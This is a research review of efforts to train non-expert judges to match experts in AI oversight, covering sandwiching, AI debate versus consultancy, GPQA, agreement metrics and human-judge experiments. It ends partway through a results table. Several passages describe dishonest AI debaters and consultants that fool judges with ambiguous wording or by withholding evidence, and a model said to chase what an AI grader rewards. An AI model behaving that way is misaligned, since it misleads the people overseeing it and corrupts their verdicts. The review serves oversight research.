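# Training non-expert judges to make expert distinctions on hard questions

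## The lay judge, the expert and the hard question

Companies that build large AI models rely on people to judge the models' work. These judges compare answers, read summaries and review code, and the companies use their verdicts to train and test the models. Many of the judges are not specialists. On many questions, a careful non-specialist picks the same answer as a specialist, but when they disagree, a model trained on the non-specialist's verdicts learns to produce whatever that person finds convincing. It is an open question whether people can learn in hours or weeks to make the distinctions that specialists need years to learn.

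A lay judge is a person without expert training in the subject who must decide which answer or output is right or better. An expert label is the verdict of one or more trained specialists that an experimenter uses as the standard. An easy item is a question that untrained people mostly answer as experts do, and a hard item is one they mostly answer differently. A question that laypeople and experts get wrong in the same way therefore counts as easy. Expert labels can also be wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a method for finding bad questions in benchmarks, the question sets on which developers score their models, from odd patterns in the responses. Across nine widely used benchmarks, experts found real flaws in up to 84% of the questions the method ranked as most suspicious.

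### Judging work that one cannot fully check

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* gives the example of raters who cannot tell from reading a model's code whether it will run. It also lists limited attention, cognitive biases, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of error in human ratings. These errors are systematic, which makes them worse than noise. Random errors mostly cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a shared blind spot does not, and training pushes the model straight towards it. This can happen without anyone designing the model to deceive. As Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a system that learns from human verdicts may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

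Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ask for supervision (labels, reward signals or written critiques) that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance. The usual idea, as UK AISI puts it, is to reduce harder problems to easier ones where human judgment is reliable. A person must still judge the easier problems, and the method fails if they judge wrongly.

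In debate, two AI systems (or two people standing in for them) argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving and Askell illustrate this with a choice of holiday, where one side proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Alaska's advocate objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alaska's advocate has no further reply, the judge can settle on Bali without having had to think of the passport problem unaided. The hypothesis is that debate produces true and useful answers when both sides argue as well as possible.

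Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, tries to persuade the judge. No opponent points out what the adviser left out. Amplification instead splits a hard question into easier ones, which people or models answer, and someone then combines the answers.

The same difficulty remains when the judge is another AI. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and he offers no measurement for it.

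### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), proposed practising oversight on tasks where some people can still check the model's work, because otherwise no one can tell whether the oversight succeeded. Researchers would choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. Cotra called this sandwiching. Her running example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that had absorbed far more about illness than a layperson knows but tended to write like a random internet user.

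The experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result. In the comments on her post, Cotra endorsed the strict reading of this rule, which allows no data from the experts anywhere in training. One commenter doubted that the problem has a good solution, since people have been living with it for centuries. For example, a business owner knows what she wants from a contract but doesn't know the law, while her lawyer knows the law but not what she wants, and together they rarely write as good a contract as a legally trained owner would.

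The rule complicates training the judges. A judge who has practised on a few hundred items with expert labels has had expert help, so the experiment no longer resembles the situation it imitates, in which no expert labels exist. Bowman and colleagues suggest that later work could let participants practise on a different task from the one being tested. The training then has to transfer, meaning that it has to improve judgment on items or kinds of item that the judge never practised on.

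Their own experiment was a relaxed version of the sandwich. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced live experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes to answer, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each task, with 100 questions in each condition.

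| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, pooled vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants working with the model did better than either did alone, which is encouraging, but they still fell short of the experts. (The MMLU expert figure is only a guess at what a committee of experts would score.) For training, the more relevant result is how much participants improved with practice. They saw the correct answer after every question, which was in effect feedback training. Their accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work, and three of the eight did not improve at all. Eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion,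 and Bowman and colleagues had not expected questions this varied to teach reusable lessons about content. The participants did learn to put each answer choice to the model as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, and to trust it more on facts than on long chains of reasoning.

They also became more confident. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it. When the group's pooled confidence was at its maximum of 99%, the group was right 81% of the time.

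Bowman and colleagues dropped two of their ten participants, one from each task, because they outscored the model without its help, with 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. They could not fully rule out cheating, but thought these two were simply very good at trivia and speed-reading. Removing them made sense for a sandwiching experiment, which needs a model that does better than the non-experts but worse than experts. The two cases also show how widely ability varies among people counted as non-experts.

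### GPQA, and the machine as expert

Clever, motivated laypeople with internet access did poorly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Experts wrote the questions to be hard to answer by searching the web. Other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts with web access answered 34% correctly. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The non-experts spent over 35 minutes on the average question and could earn large bonuses, according to a post on an NYU website by one of the benchmark's makers.

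A sample question describes two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which energy difference would make them clearly distinguishable. A physicist knows that a short lifetime makes a state's energy uncertain, calculates that the uncertainty is a bit under a millionth of an electronvolt, and picks the only option larger than that. Someone who doesn't know which principle applies wouldn't know what to search for.

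Experts agreed with the question's writer 65% of the time, but the NYU post explains that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert later described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The other 26% of questions may contain mistakes or have no single right answer, although some of the disagreement will come from experts whose knowledge doesn't overlap.

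Most model scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Each question had to be answered correctly by two experts, or by one if the other had made a demonstrable mistake, and, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, by no more than one of three non-experts. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 65% expert accuracy and 34% non-expert accuracy beside its model scores as though they described these 198 questions. Neither figure can, because the expert figure is for the complete set and the selection rule caps non-expert accuracy on Diamond at one third, just under 34%. The comparison between humans and models is therefore rough and slightly favors the models.

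In Vals AI's ranking, GPT-3.5 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50%. By September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 95.45%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models because scores had saturated. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, and now lists the test as a legacy evaluation in its guide *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

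On this kind of question, then, sandwiching no longer has experts who are more capable than the model. GPT-6 Astra disagrees with the answer key on about seven of 198 questions, and the score doesn't show whether the model or the key is wrong. The NYU post puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%, and its guess is near the top of that range. Once scores pass that share, further gains would mostly mean that models are getting better at predicting the mistakes question writers make. A lay judge who learned to agree with the key on every question would be learning some of those mistakes too.

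Cotra anticipated this stage. If a set of tools lets less capable people match more capable ones in several domains and at several levels of ability, she sees no particular reason for it to stop working when the model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. That is a reasonable bet as long as the model is only slightly better. It also depends on keeping the experts' knowledge out of the tools, since a method that relies on that knowledge will fail once no experts can supply it. Exam questions with an answer key are only a small part of what models do. Experiments with a real expert at the top are still possible wherever specialists remain ahead of the model, or wherever the experimenter can artificially handicap the lay judge, as Bowman and colleagues did with their five-minute limit.

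### A threshold for judges

Irving and Askell think debate could help or hurt, depending on the judge. If a judge will drop a bias once somebody points it out, an honest debater will do so, and the judge will reach a better verdict than they would have alone. But if the judge readily accepts whatever confirms the bias, the debater who appeals to it wins, and a system trained to win will learn to do the same. If debate does amplify judges' strengths and weaknesses in this way, there should be a threshold of ability above which it works and below which it fails.

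They call this model only an intuition and name two ways it could fail. The middle region, where debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails, might be very wide. Or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. The second possibility is more troubling for training, because someone whom a course has brought well above the threshold on easy questions might still be below it on hard ones.

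There is a little evidence on how judges fail. Irving and Askell tried an informal debate, judged by a layperson, on a question in theoretical computer science (whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal). The layperson sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected. In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the truthful side. Irving and Askell themselves say that two debates among colleagues prove nothing. UK AISI points to OpenAI's later experiments with human debaters, in which dishonest debaters could win through ambiguous wording or with long arguments whose flaw was hard to find. Removing a judge's bias would not by itself protect against either trick.

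If a threshold exists, researchers can look for people above it or help others reach it. Irving and Askell hoped to find "superjudges", by analogy with the superforecasters of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The project found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who kept that advantage for years. Their skill came from particular methods and habits of thought, and it improved with careful practice and when they worked in teams. Brief instruction in probability also significantly improved ordinary forecasters' predictions, and the benefit was still there one to two years later.

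Irving and Askell give no figure for the size of that gain. The analogy is also weak in places. Forecasters eventually find out who was right, whereas debate is meant to settle questions for which no other source of truth exists. Forecasters also don't face an opponent who has studied their weaknesses and exploits them. For that reason, Irving and Askell insist that experiments use skilled debaters. If the liars are clumsy, honesty will seem to win, but the result won't show what happens once the liars improve.

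Four of Irving and Askell's research questions are about the judges themselves. Are untrained people good enough? Can good judges be identified, ideally without already knowing the right answers? Does skill at judging in one domain carry over to another? And can practice, debiasing, argument mapping, tournaments or peer review make people better at it? (The rest concern which questions people answer well, what rules would make debates easier to judge, and whether teams do better than individuals.) Transfer between domains matters most, because training is only possible where somebody knows the answers. If judging skill stays in the domain where it was learned, there is little reason to trust it against new arguments from a capable AI. Irving and Askell grant that expertise often fails to carry over, but hope that the ability to weigh an argument might still do so. They had no data on this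 in 2019. Akbir Khan and colleagues trained human judges for a debate experiment a few years later.

### Three ways for a question to be hard

"Hard" has so far covered several different predicaments, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

The judge may lack information. Any of Bowman's participants could have answered most of the QuALITY questions after half an hour with the story. Irving and Askell built a purer case, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees only the rectangles they draw and, at the end, one pixel revealed by each debater. The "expert" here is just whoever has seen the picture. Helping the judge means showing them the right fact, and training can at most teach them what to ask for. Irving and Askell note that a debate about a coin flip that only the debaters saw would be pointless, because the judge would have nothing to check.

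The judge may lack background knowledge, and GPQA is the clear example. The judge can read the whole question and search the whole web, but this doesn't help, because they can't tell which pages are relevant or understand them once found. One GPQA physics question mentions the Kraus operators of a quantum state, and an expert quoted in the NYU post objected that channels have such operators and states do not. A layperson could memorise that correction in a minute and be no better at spotting the next error. General training in judging arguments seems unlikely to replace a degree, though an honest adviser might supply the knowledge needed for one particular question.

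The judge may also be unable to see a distinction that experts see. The judge has all the evidence and needs little background, or background that is easily explained, but two things that look different to an expert look the same to the judge. This can happen with two medical scans, or with two passages of prose, one of them written by a machine. Go provides an extreme example. Cotra remarks that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably made moves that top players could not even reliably recognise as good, although they could see the whole board and knew the rules thoroughly. In principle, this is the kind of difficulty that training on labelled examples is most likely to overcome, since people usually learn to see distinctions through practice with feedback. It is also the kind where a lay judge will find it hardest to say what went wrong, because the expert often can't put the distinction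 into words.

Real items mix these. A doctor reading a scan uses knowledge of anatomy as well as a trained eye, and may also have the patient's history. But if an experiment brings lay judges to expert level by showing them a hidden paragraph, it has supplied missing information, and its success should not count as evidence that people can learn to read scans.

### Measuring whether a judge has improved

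The obvious measure is the share of items on which judge and expert agree. It misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose an expert and a lay judge each go through 100 answers, each call 90 of them sound and 10 flawed, and agree on 86. That looks impressive until one works out what two people with those habits would achieve by sorting the answers at random: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa corrects for this:

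κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, chance-corrected agreement is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge caught three of the ten answers the expert called flawed.

Kappa treats the judge's verdicts as a single heap. For training, it helps to separate two things that can change independently. Discrimination is how well the judge tells flawed items from sound ones. Response bias is a leaning towards one verdict whatever the item. Call it a hit when the judge says "flawed" of an item the expert also called flawed, and a false alarm when the judge says "flawed" of a sound one. Discrimination is then

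d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.8) about 0.84. A judge who says "flawed" equally often to both kinds of item has a d′ of 0, however often that is.

Suppose a training course raises a judge's hit rate from 60% to 80% and false alarm rate from 40% to 60%, on a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound items.

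| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | κ | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| After training | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| If false alarms had stayed put | 80% | 40% | 70% | 0.40 | 1.09 |

The judge's accuracy has not changed, because each extra flaw caught comes with an extra sound answer wrongly marked as flawed. Reporting only the hits would hide this and show a gain of twenty points. The small rise in d′, from 0.51 to 0.59, is weak evidence of improvement because it depends on assuming that the judge's impressions of flawed and sound answers follow normal curves of equal width. The judge has mostly learned to call more answers flawed. If the judge had learned to tell flawed answers from sound ones, the results would look more like the bottom row, with the same extra hits, no new false alarms and roughly double the d′.

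## Debate judges trained on easy stories and tested on hard ones

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) trained human judges on easy questions, showing them the right answer each time, and then had them judge hard questions without feedback. The judges got 88% of the hard questions right when they had a debate to read, compared with 60% without any help. The study doesn't show how much the training contributed, because it was designed to test debate and had no untrained judges for comparison.

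The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test used in Bowman's sandwiching experiment. Unlike Bowman's participants, Khan's judges could not read the story. They saw only a question, two possible answers and the passages the debaters chose to quote. The debaters were two copies of one AI model (GPT-4-Turbo in the main test), and both had the full text. Most of the stories were science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s, which the judges were unlikely to have read.

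Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, and from the second round on they could attack each other's earlier arguments. The model wrote 16 drafts of every argument, and another copy of the model, which had no access to the story, picked the most convincing one. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones in green on the judge's screen. Consultancy worked much the same way, but with a single adviser, who had 300 words a round and argued for the right answer half the time. Both formats had one version in which judges read a finished transcript and another in which they asked questions between rounds.

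### From thirty recruits to twenty-one judges

Khan and colleagues hired 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. They asked for fluent English speakers with strong general reasoning skills, so the judges were laypeople but not representative of the public.

In the training week, each recruit answered 24 questions, six in each version of debate and consultancy, and saw the correct answer after each one. The questions came from the easy part of QuALITY and were about articles from the online magazine Slate. One was why the author tells a story about his vehicle (to make a point about the economy). Khan and colleagues chose easy questions because they wanted a method that carries over from easy, labelled data to hard, unlabelled data. For the same reason, judges were never to see the correct answers to the hard questions.

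In the filtering week that followed, the recruits judged another 24 questions, all hard ones about science-fiction stories, and got no feedback. Khan and colleagues then dropped nine of the thirty recruits. They cut anyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and anyone whose explanations of their verdicts the researchers rated low. They chose these measures because ranking judges by accuracy would have meant using the answers to the hard questions.

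Training judges in how to state their confidence went less smoothly. The website had been showing them a score that rewards honesty about uncertainty, so that someone who is 70% sure does best, on average, by saying 70%. Many judges concluded that they should always claim maximum confidence to score well. Khan and colleagues removed the score and had the remaining 21 judges spend an hour or two on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

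Those 21 then judged seven batches of hard questions over five weeks, while the researchers tried different models and prompts. They made 2,362 judgments in this phase, about 112 each on average, again without feedback. The main test began in December 2023, used 47 new questions and produced 953 judgments.

### Accuracy, confidence and mistakes

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
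| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% | 92.5% |

Judges choose between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The accuracy figure for people who read the whole story comes from QuALITY's own readers, who had no time limit. Khan and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because they kept only questions that all of those readers had answered correctly. Even so, judges who read a debate were nearly as accurate as people who had read the story. The 60% figure is only a rough baseline because it comes from a separate run on 24 other questions.

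Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether or not they could ask questions. The difference was clear for finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and only just significant for interactive ones (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not improve accuracy in debates, which surprised Khan and colleagues, because judges could have used questions to steer the debate towards whatever puzzled them.

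Judges also estimated their chance of being right more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge states and the true answer (0 is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25). Judges were underconfident in debates. Among finished debates, accepting only verdicts the judge was at least 75% sure of would keep 65% of the questions and raise accuracy to 94%.

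Pooling several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised debate accuracy to between 95% and 98%. This suggests that most mistakes did not come from weaknesses all the judges shared. But each judge read a newly generated debate, even on the same question, so pooling also averaged out differences in transcript quality.

The judges chose the wrong answer 161 times, in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read each case alongside the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and recorded what went wrong. A case could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

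| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of the dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| Judge believed the consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Judge misread or overlooked something | 11% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a wrong intuition | 3% | 5% |
| Judge reasoned badly | 4% | 2% |
| Judge clicked the wrong answer | 3% | 4% |
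| Debater or consultant for the right answer chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| Debater for the right answer failed to respond to the other side | – | 26% |
| Transcript was confusing | 1% | 9% |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotes | 5% | 26% |
| Right answer was only implied in the story | 4% | 14% |

(The table leaves out two rare causes, unanswered questions from the judge and unverified quotes.) Debate verdicts were usually wrong because the debater arguing for the right answer didn't quote a decisive passage from the story. The judges' own mistakes account for at most 36% of the wrong debate verdicts, or about four percentage points of accuracy. Better judges could have gained little more than that, unless they had learned to recognize the right answer even when it was argued poorly. Consultancy left much more room for improvement. A consultant who offers no contrary evidence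 may be honest or may be hiding it, and the judges could rarely find out which by asking.

### How much the training explains

Every judge in the experiment went through the training week, and none took a test beforehand. The paper calls the people in the no-help condition naive, but they were presumably the same trained judges working without a transcript, since Khan and colleagues describe no second round of recruitment and 480 judgments on 24 questions makes 20 per question. If so, the 28-point difference between 60% and 88% measures what a debate adds for people who have all had the training, and it can't show whether the training had any effect.

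Filtering cannot explain the advantage of debate over consultancy either, because the same 21 people judged both, but it can explain part of the 88%. Khan and colleagues later found that ranking the recruits by the filter gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy, so dropping the judges who disagreed most had largely meant dropping the least accurate. The appendix on recruitment gives no scores for the nine who left. If those nine had judged 75% of the debates correctly, the average for all thirty would have been about 84%. If they had guessed, it would have been about 77%. The filter therefore probably added a few points, and at most about eleven if nobody did worse than chance.

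Irving and Askell had asked whether researchers can pick out good judges without knowing the right answers, and with this filter they could. But the filter relies on most of the judges being right, so on a question that misleads nearly everyone, it would throw out the few who were not misled.

Practice on the hard questions had no visible effect. Accuracy on finished debates stayed between 86% and 92% in every batch, and the main test, at 88%, was in the lower half of that range. The debaters changed between batches, which could hide some learning, but the judges did about as well in the early batches as in later ones. Either a week with easy articles taught the judges all they needed, or they could already do the task before that week.

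The second possibility is quite plausible, given how Khan and colleagues selected their hard questions. They chose questions that everyone who read the story without a time limit answered correctly and judged clear and answerable, but that fewer than half of those given only 45 seconds with the story answered correctly. These questions were hard only because the judge lacked information.

In this task, moving from easy to hard questions also changed the judge's job less than the debater's. A QuALITY question counts as hard when people who skim the story tend to miss the answer, but in a debate, finding the answer in the text is the debaters' job. Some of the difficulty still affected the judge, as the table shows, since a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts involved answers that were hard to prove with quotes. But a judge who had learned to trust green quotes and be wary of everything else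 could have applied that lesson to both easy and hard questions. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey midway through the project, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters were stronger than the judges only in what they could see, and that future models may also reason better than their judges. They also doubt that debate would work on this task without verified quotes, because a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

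### Human debaters and constant feedback

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had run a similar experiment with human debaters between February and August 2023 (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). Their 19 participants took turns arguing and judging. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six belonged to the research team. The stories again came from QuALITY, and the judge saw only what the debaters quoted, which averaged 3.5% of the text in a debate. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Because some of the questions were arguable, Michael and colleagues estimated that judges could be right at most about 92.5% of the time.

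These judges got far more training than Khan's. They learned the right answer after every debate, on the hard questions themselves, and they knew the tricks of dishonest debaters because they had had to use them as debaters. Yet they did no better than Khan's judges, who had spent one week getting feedback on easy magazine articles. The debaters and the rules differed too much for a fair comparison, but the results don't show a large benefit from months of feedback on hard questions.

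Accuracy varied widely between judges. The best two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. With gaps that wide, choosing good judges could easily improve accuracy more than training them.

Feedback didn't cure overconfidence either. When Michael and colleagues' judges were at least 95% sure of their verdict in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Their scoring rule gave them every reason to be careful:

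score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gives to the right answer and t is the number of times they ask for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, while a judge who gives the right answer only a 1% chance loses 6.6 points. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. On this measure, judges facing a human consultant would have done better to toss a coin, even though they picked the right answer three times out of four. Khan's judges erred towards caution in debates, perhaps because of the calibration game, or perhaps because the website didn't let them go above 95%.

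Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the humans and found no real difference in accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%), because GPT-4 was less convincing when it argued for wrong answers. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, and judges did worse when GPT-4 was telling the truth (74% right). The judges were no more skilled when they faced GPT-4. Irving and Askell had warned that weak debaters would make honesty look easy in this way. A few months later, debate regained its advantage with Khan's debaters, which were better at finding quotes. The accuracy figures from both studies describe how well judges coped with the debaters of 2023.

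### Two earlier null results

Debate had done poorly in an early test on the same kind of question. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to produce a short argument for each of two answers, along with one to three quotes from the story. The judges, 194 online workers who had passed a reading test, had 90 seconds with the story. They saw it alone, with the quotes highlighted, or with both the quotes and the arguments.

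The quotes improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On about half of the questions (those whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers), accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotes and 71.7% with quotes and arguments. Workers who said in a later survey that they had read the quotes were more accurate than those who said they had not. Whether they had read the arguments made no significant difference.

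This experiment also comes closest to measuring a learning curve. The workers saw whether they were right after every question, and Parrish and colleagues tracked those who answered at least 50 questions in one condition. Accuracy rose by about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten. It rose by about as much for people who saw no arguments, so the workers were probably getting used to the task, or better at searching a story quickly, rather than learning to judge arguments.

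In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues then added counter-arguments, gave judges five minutes and selected them much more strictly, keeping the 16 most accurate of 32 people from a pilot. These judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with the story and quotes, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments (the rest include questions they declined to answer). The difference was not statistically significant, so even strict selection based on known right answers was not enough to make debate useful.

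Michael and colleagues suggest that debate worked in 2023 and not in 2022 because the option of another round made their debaters argue better, letting judges ask questions helped, and hiding the story forced judges to rely on the debate. Khan's results count against the first two explanations, because debates with a fixed three rounds worked well and questions from the judge did not help. The remaining explanations are the hidden story and any effect of the debaters' quality.

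The experiments also compared debate with different baselines. Parrish's judges had the quotes even when they had no arguments, while Khan's judges had neither in the no-help condition, so much of Khan's 28-point gain may come from the quotes. One of Khan's side experiments with AI judges supports this. The AI judges did best when they saw only the debaters' quotes, less well with quotes and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues did not try the quotes-only version on people. Debate still seems to do something that a lone adviser can't, because the opponent has a reason to quote the passage that the dishonest side left out.

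### Later tests with AI judges

Later studies of hidden-text debate replaced the human judges with AI models, which is cheaper but provides no direct evidence about training people. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues confirmed that debate beats both consultancy and answering without the text, but it did not beat giving the judge the text. They add that consultancy is a weak baseline because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

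*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives separate results for easy and hard questions, with difficulty based on a model's own answers. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on easy questions and 65.7% on hard ones. Accuracy with consultancy was exactly nine points lower in both cases, so debate helped as much on hard questions as on easy ones. In a third format, the judge heard a consultant for each answer, but the consultants did not respond to each other. Accuracy was about the same as with debate on easy questions (82.2%) and somewhat lower on hard ones (62.0%). Most of the benefit seems to come from hearing both sides, with rebuttal adding a little on hard questions.

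Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, interpret the earlier research similarly. Debate helps less when the judge can see the passage, so they think part of its advantage probably came from finding evidence rather than from checking claims better. Their own AI judges could see everything, and a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the judges tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

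### A test of the training itself

An experimenter could test what Khan's training week does by recruiting a larger group and randomly assigning half of them to training. That half would answer the 24 easy questions and see the correct answers. The other half would answer the same questions without seeing the answers, so that both groups got equally used to the website and the format. Everyone would then judge identical hard debates, and the experimenter would not exclude anyone from the analysis for disagreeing with the rest. Testing both groups without transcripts as well would show whether training had merely made people better at guessing from the question.

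The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracy rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgments. If training raised accuracy from 80% to 88%, about 330 per group would do. For a rise from 84% to 88%, the size of improvement that Parrish's workers showed with practice, it takes about 1,180. The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent, which they aren't when one person makes dozens of them, so the real numbers would be higher. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments over the whole project, so the scale is feasible.

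The experiment should also include consultancies, because Khan's judges had the most to learn there, and it should report judges' accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants. Michael's judges were right about 60% of the time with a dishonest human consultant, which implies roughly 88% with an honest one if there were equal numbers of each. If training moved those figures to 75% and 73%, the judges would be harder to fool but no more accurate overall, because they would only have learned to distrust consultants, whether honest or not.

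## Laypeople judging debates on unfamiliar science and code

In the hidden-text debates, a verified quote could give the judge the missing information. A judge who has never studied physics or programming has the harder task of weighing one side's factual claims against the other's, when the dishonest side may have made its claims up. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call this expertise-limited verification and list it among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

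Looking things up does not reliably make up for a layperson's lack of expertise. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers saw an AI model's answer to each question and could research it online. Doing so made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

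Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the transcripts of Bowman's sandwiching experiment. On the MMLU exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). The researchers suspect that many participants answered the question themselves if they could and otherwise went along with the model. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, but it catches none of the model's mistakes on questions the person knows nothing about. Debate at least prevents this strategy, because the two debaters disagree and the judge can't defer to both.

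### Ten topics and two beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They had no hidden text and could use only what the model had learned in training. The judges were 507 people from Prolific, a website that supplies participants for studies. Each judged a single debate or consultancy without looking anything up.

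The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, planets around other stars and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things). For each topic, Carro and colleagues wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements. On supersonic aircraft, the false general statement is that nobody has managed to build a plane that reliably flies at or above the speed of sound. One pair of specific statements answers a question about American policy in the 1970s. The true answer is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false answer is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable.

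Participants first chose between the two general statements, which divided them into roughly equal groups with true and false prior beliefs. They then chose between the specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading three rounds of debate, with up to 100 words per debater per round, they chose again. Each debater had to argue in line with the general statement behind its answer. Without that rule, models trained to be truthful might have started to agree with each other. In consultancy, the judge could question the adviser, which was another copy of the same model.

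The study has no separate set of easy questions. Across all the human groups, about 48% of answers given before a debate or consultancy were right, which is no better than guessing. The researchers took the true statements from sources such as NASA, but no subject expert checked the pairs. At least one label is debatable. The belief labeled true about 3D bioprinting is that it has made the artificial fabrication of human organs possible, but nobody has printed a heart or kidney fit for transplant.

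### How many judges changed their minds

Two of the groups in the table later discussed the question with other people or with AI models. Their figures here are from before that discussion, when they had only read the debate.

| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 18 | 16 |
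| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 | 21 |
| Debate, later discussed with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 | 18 |

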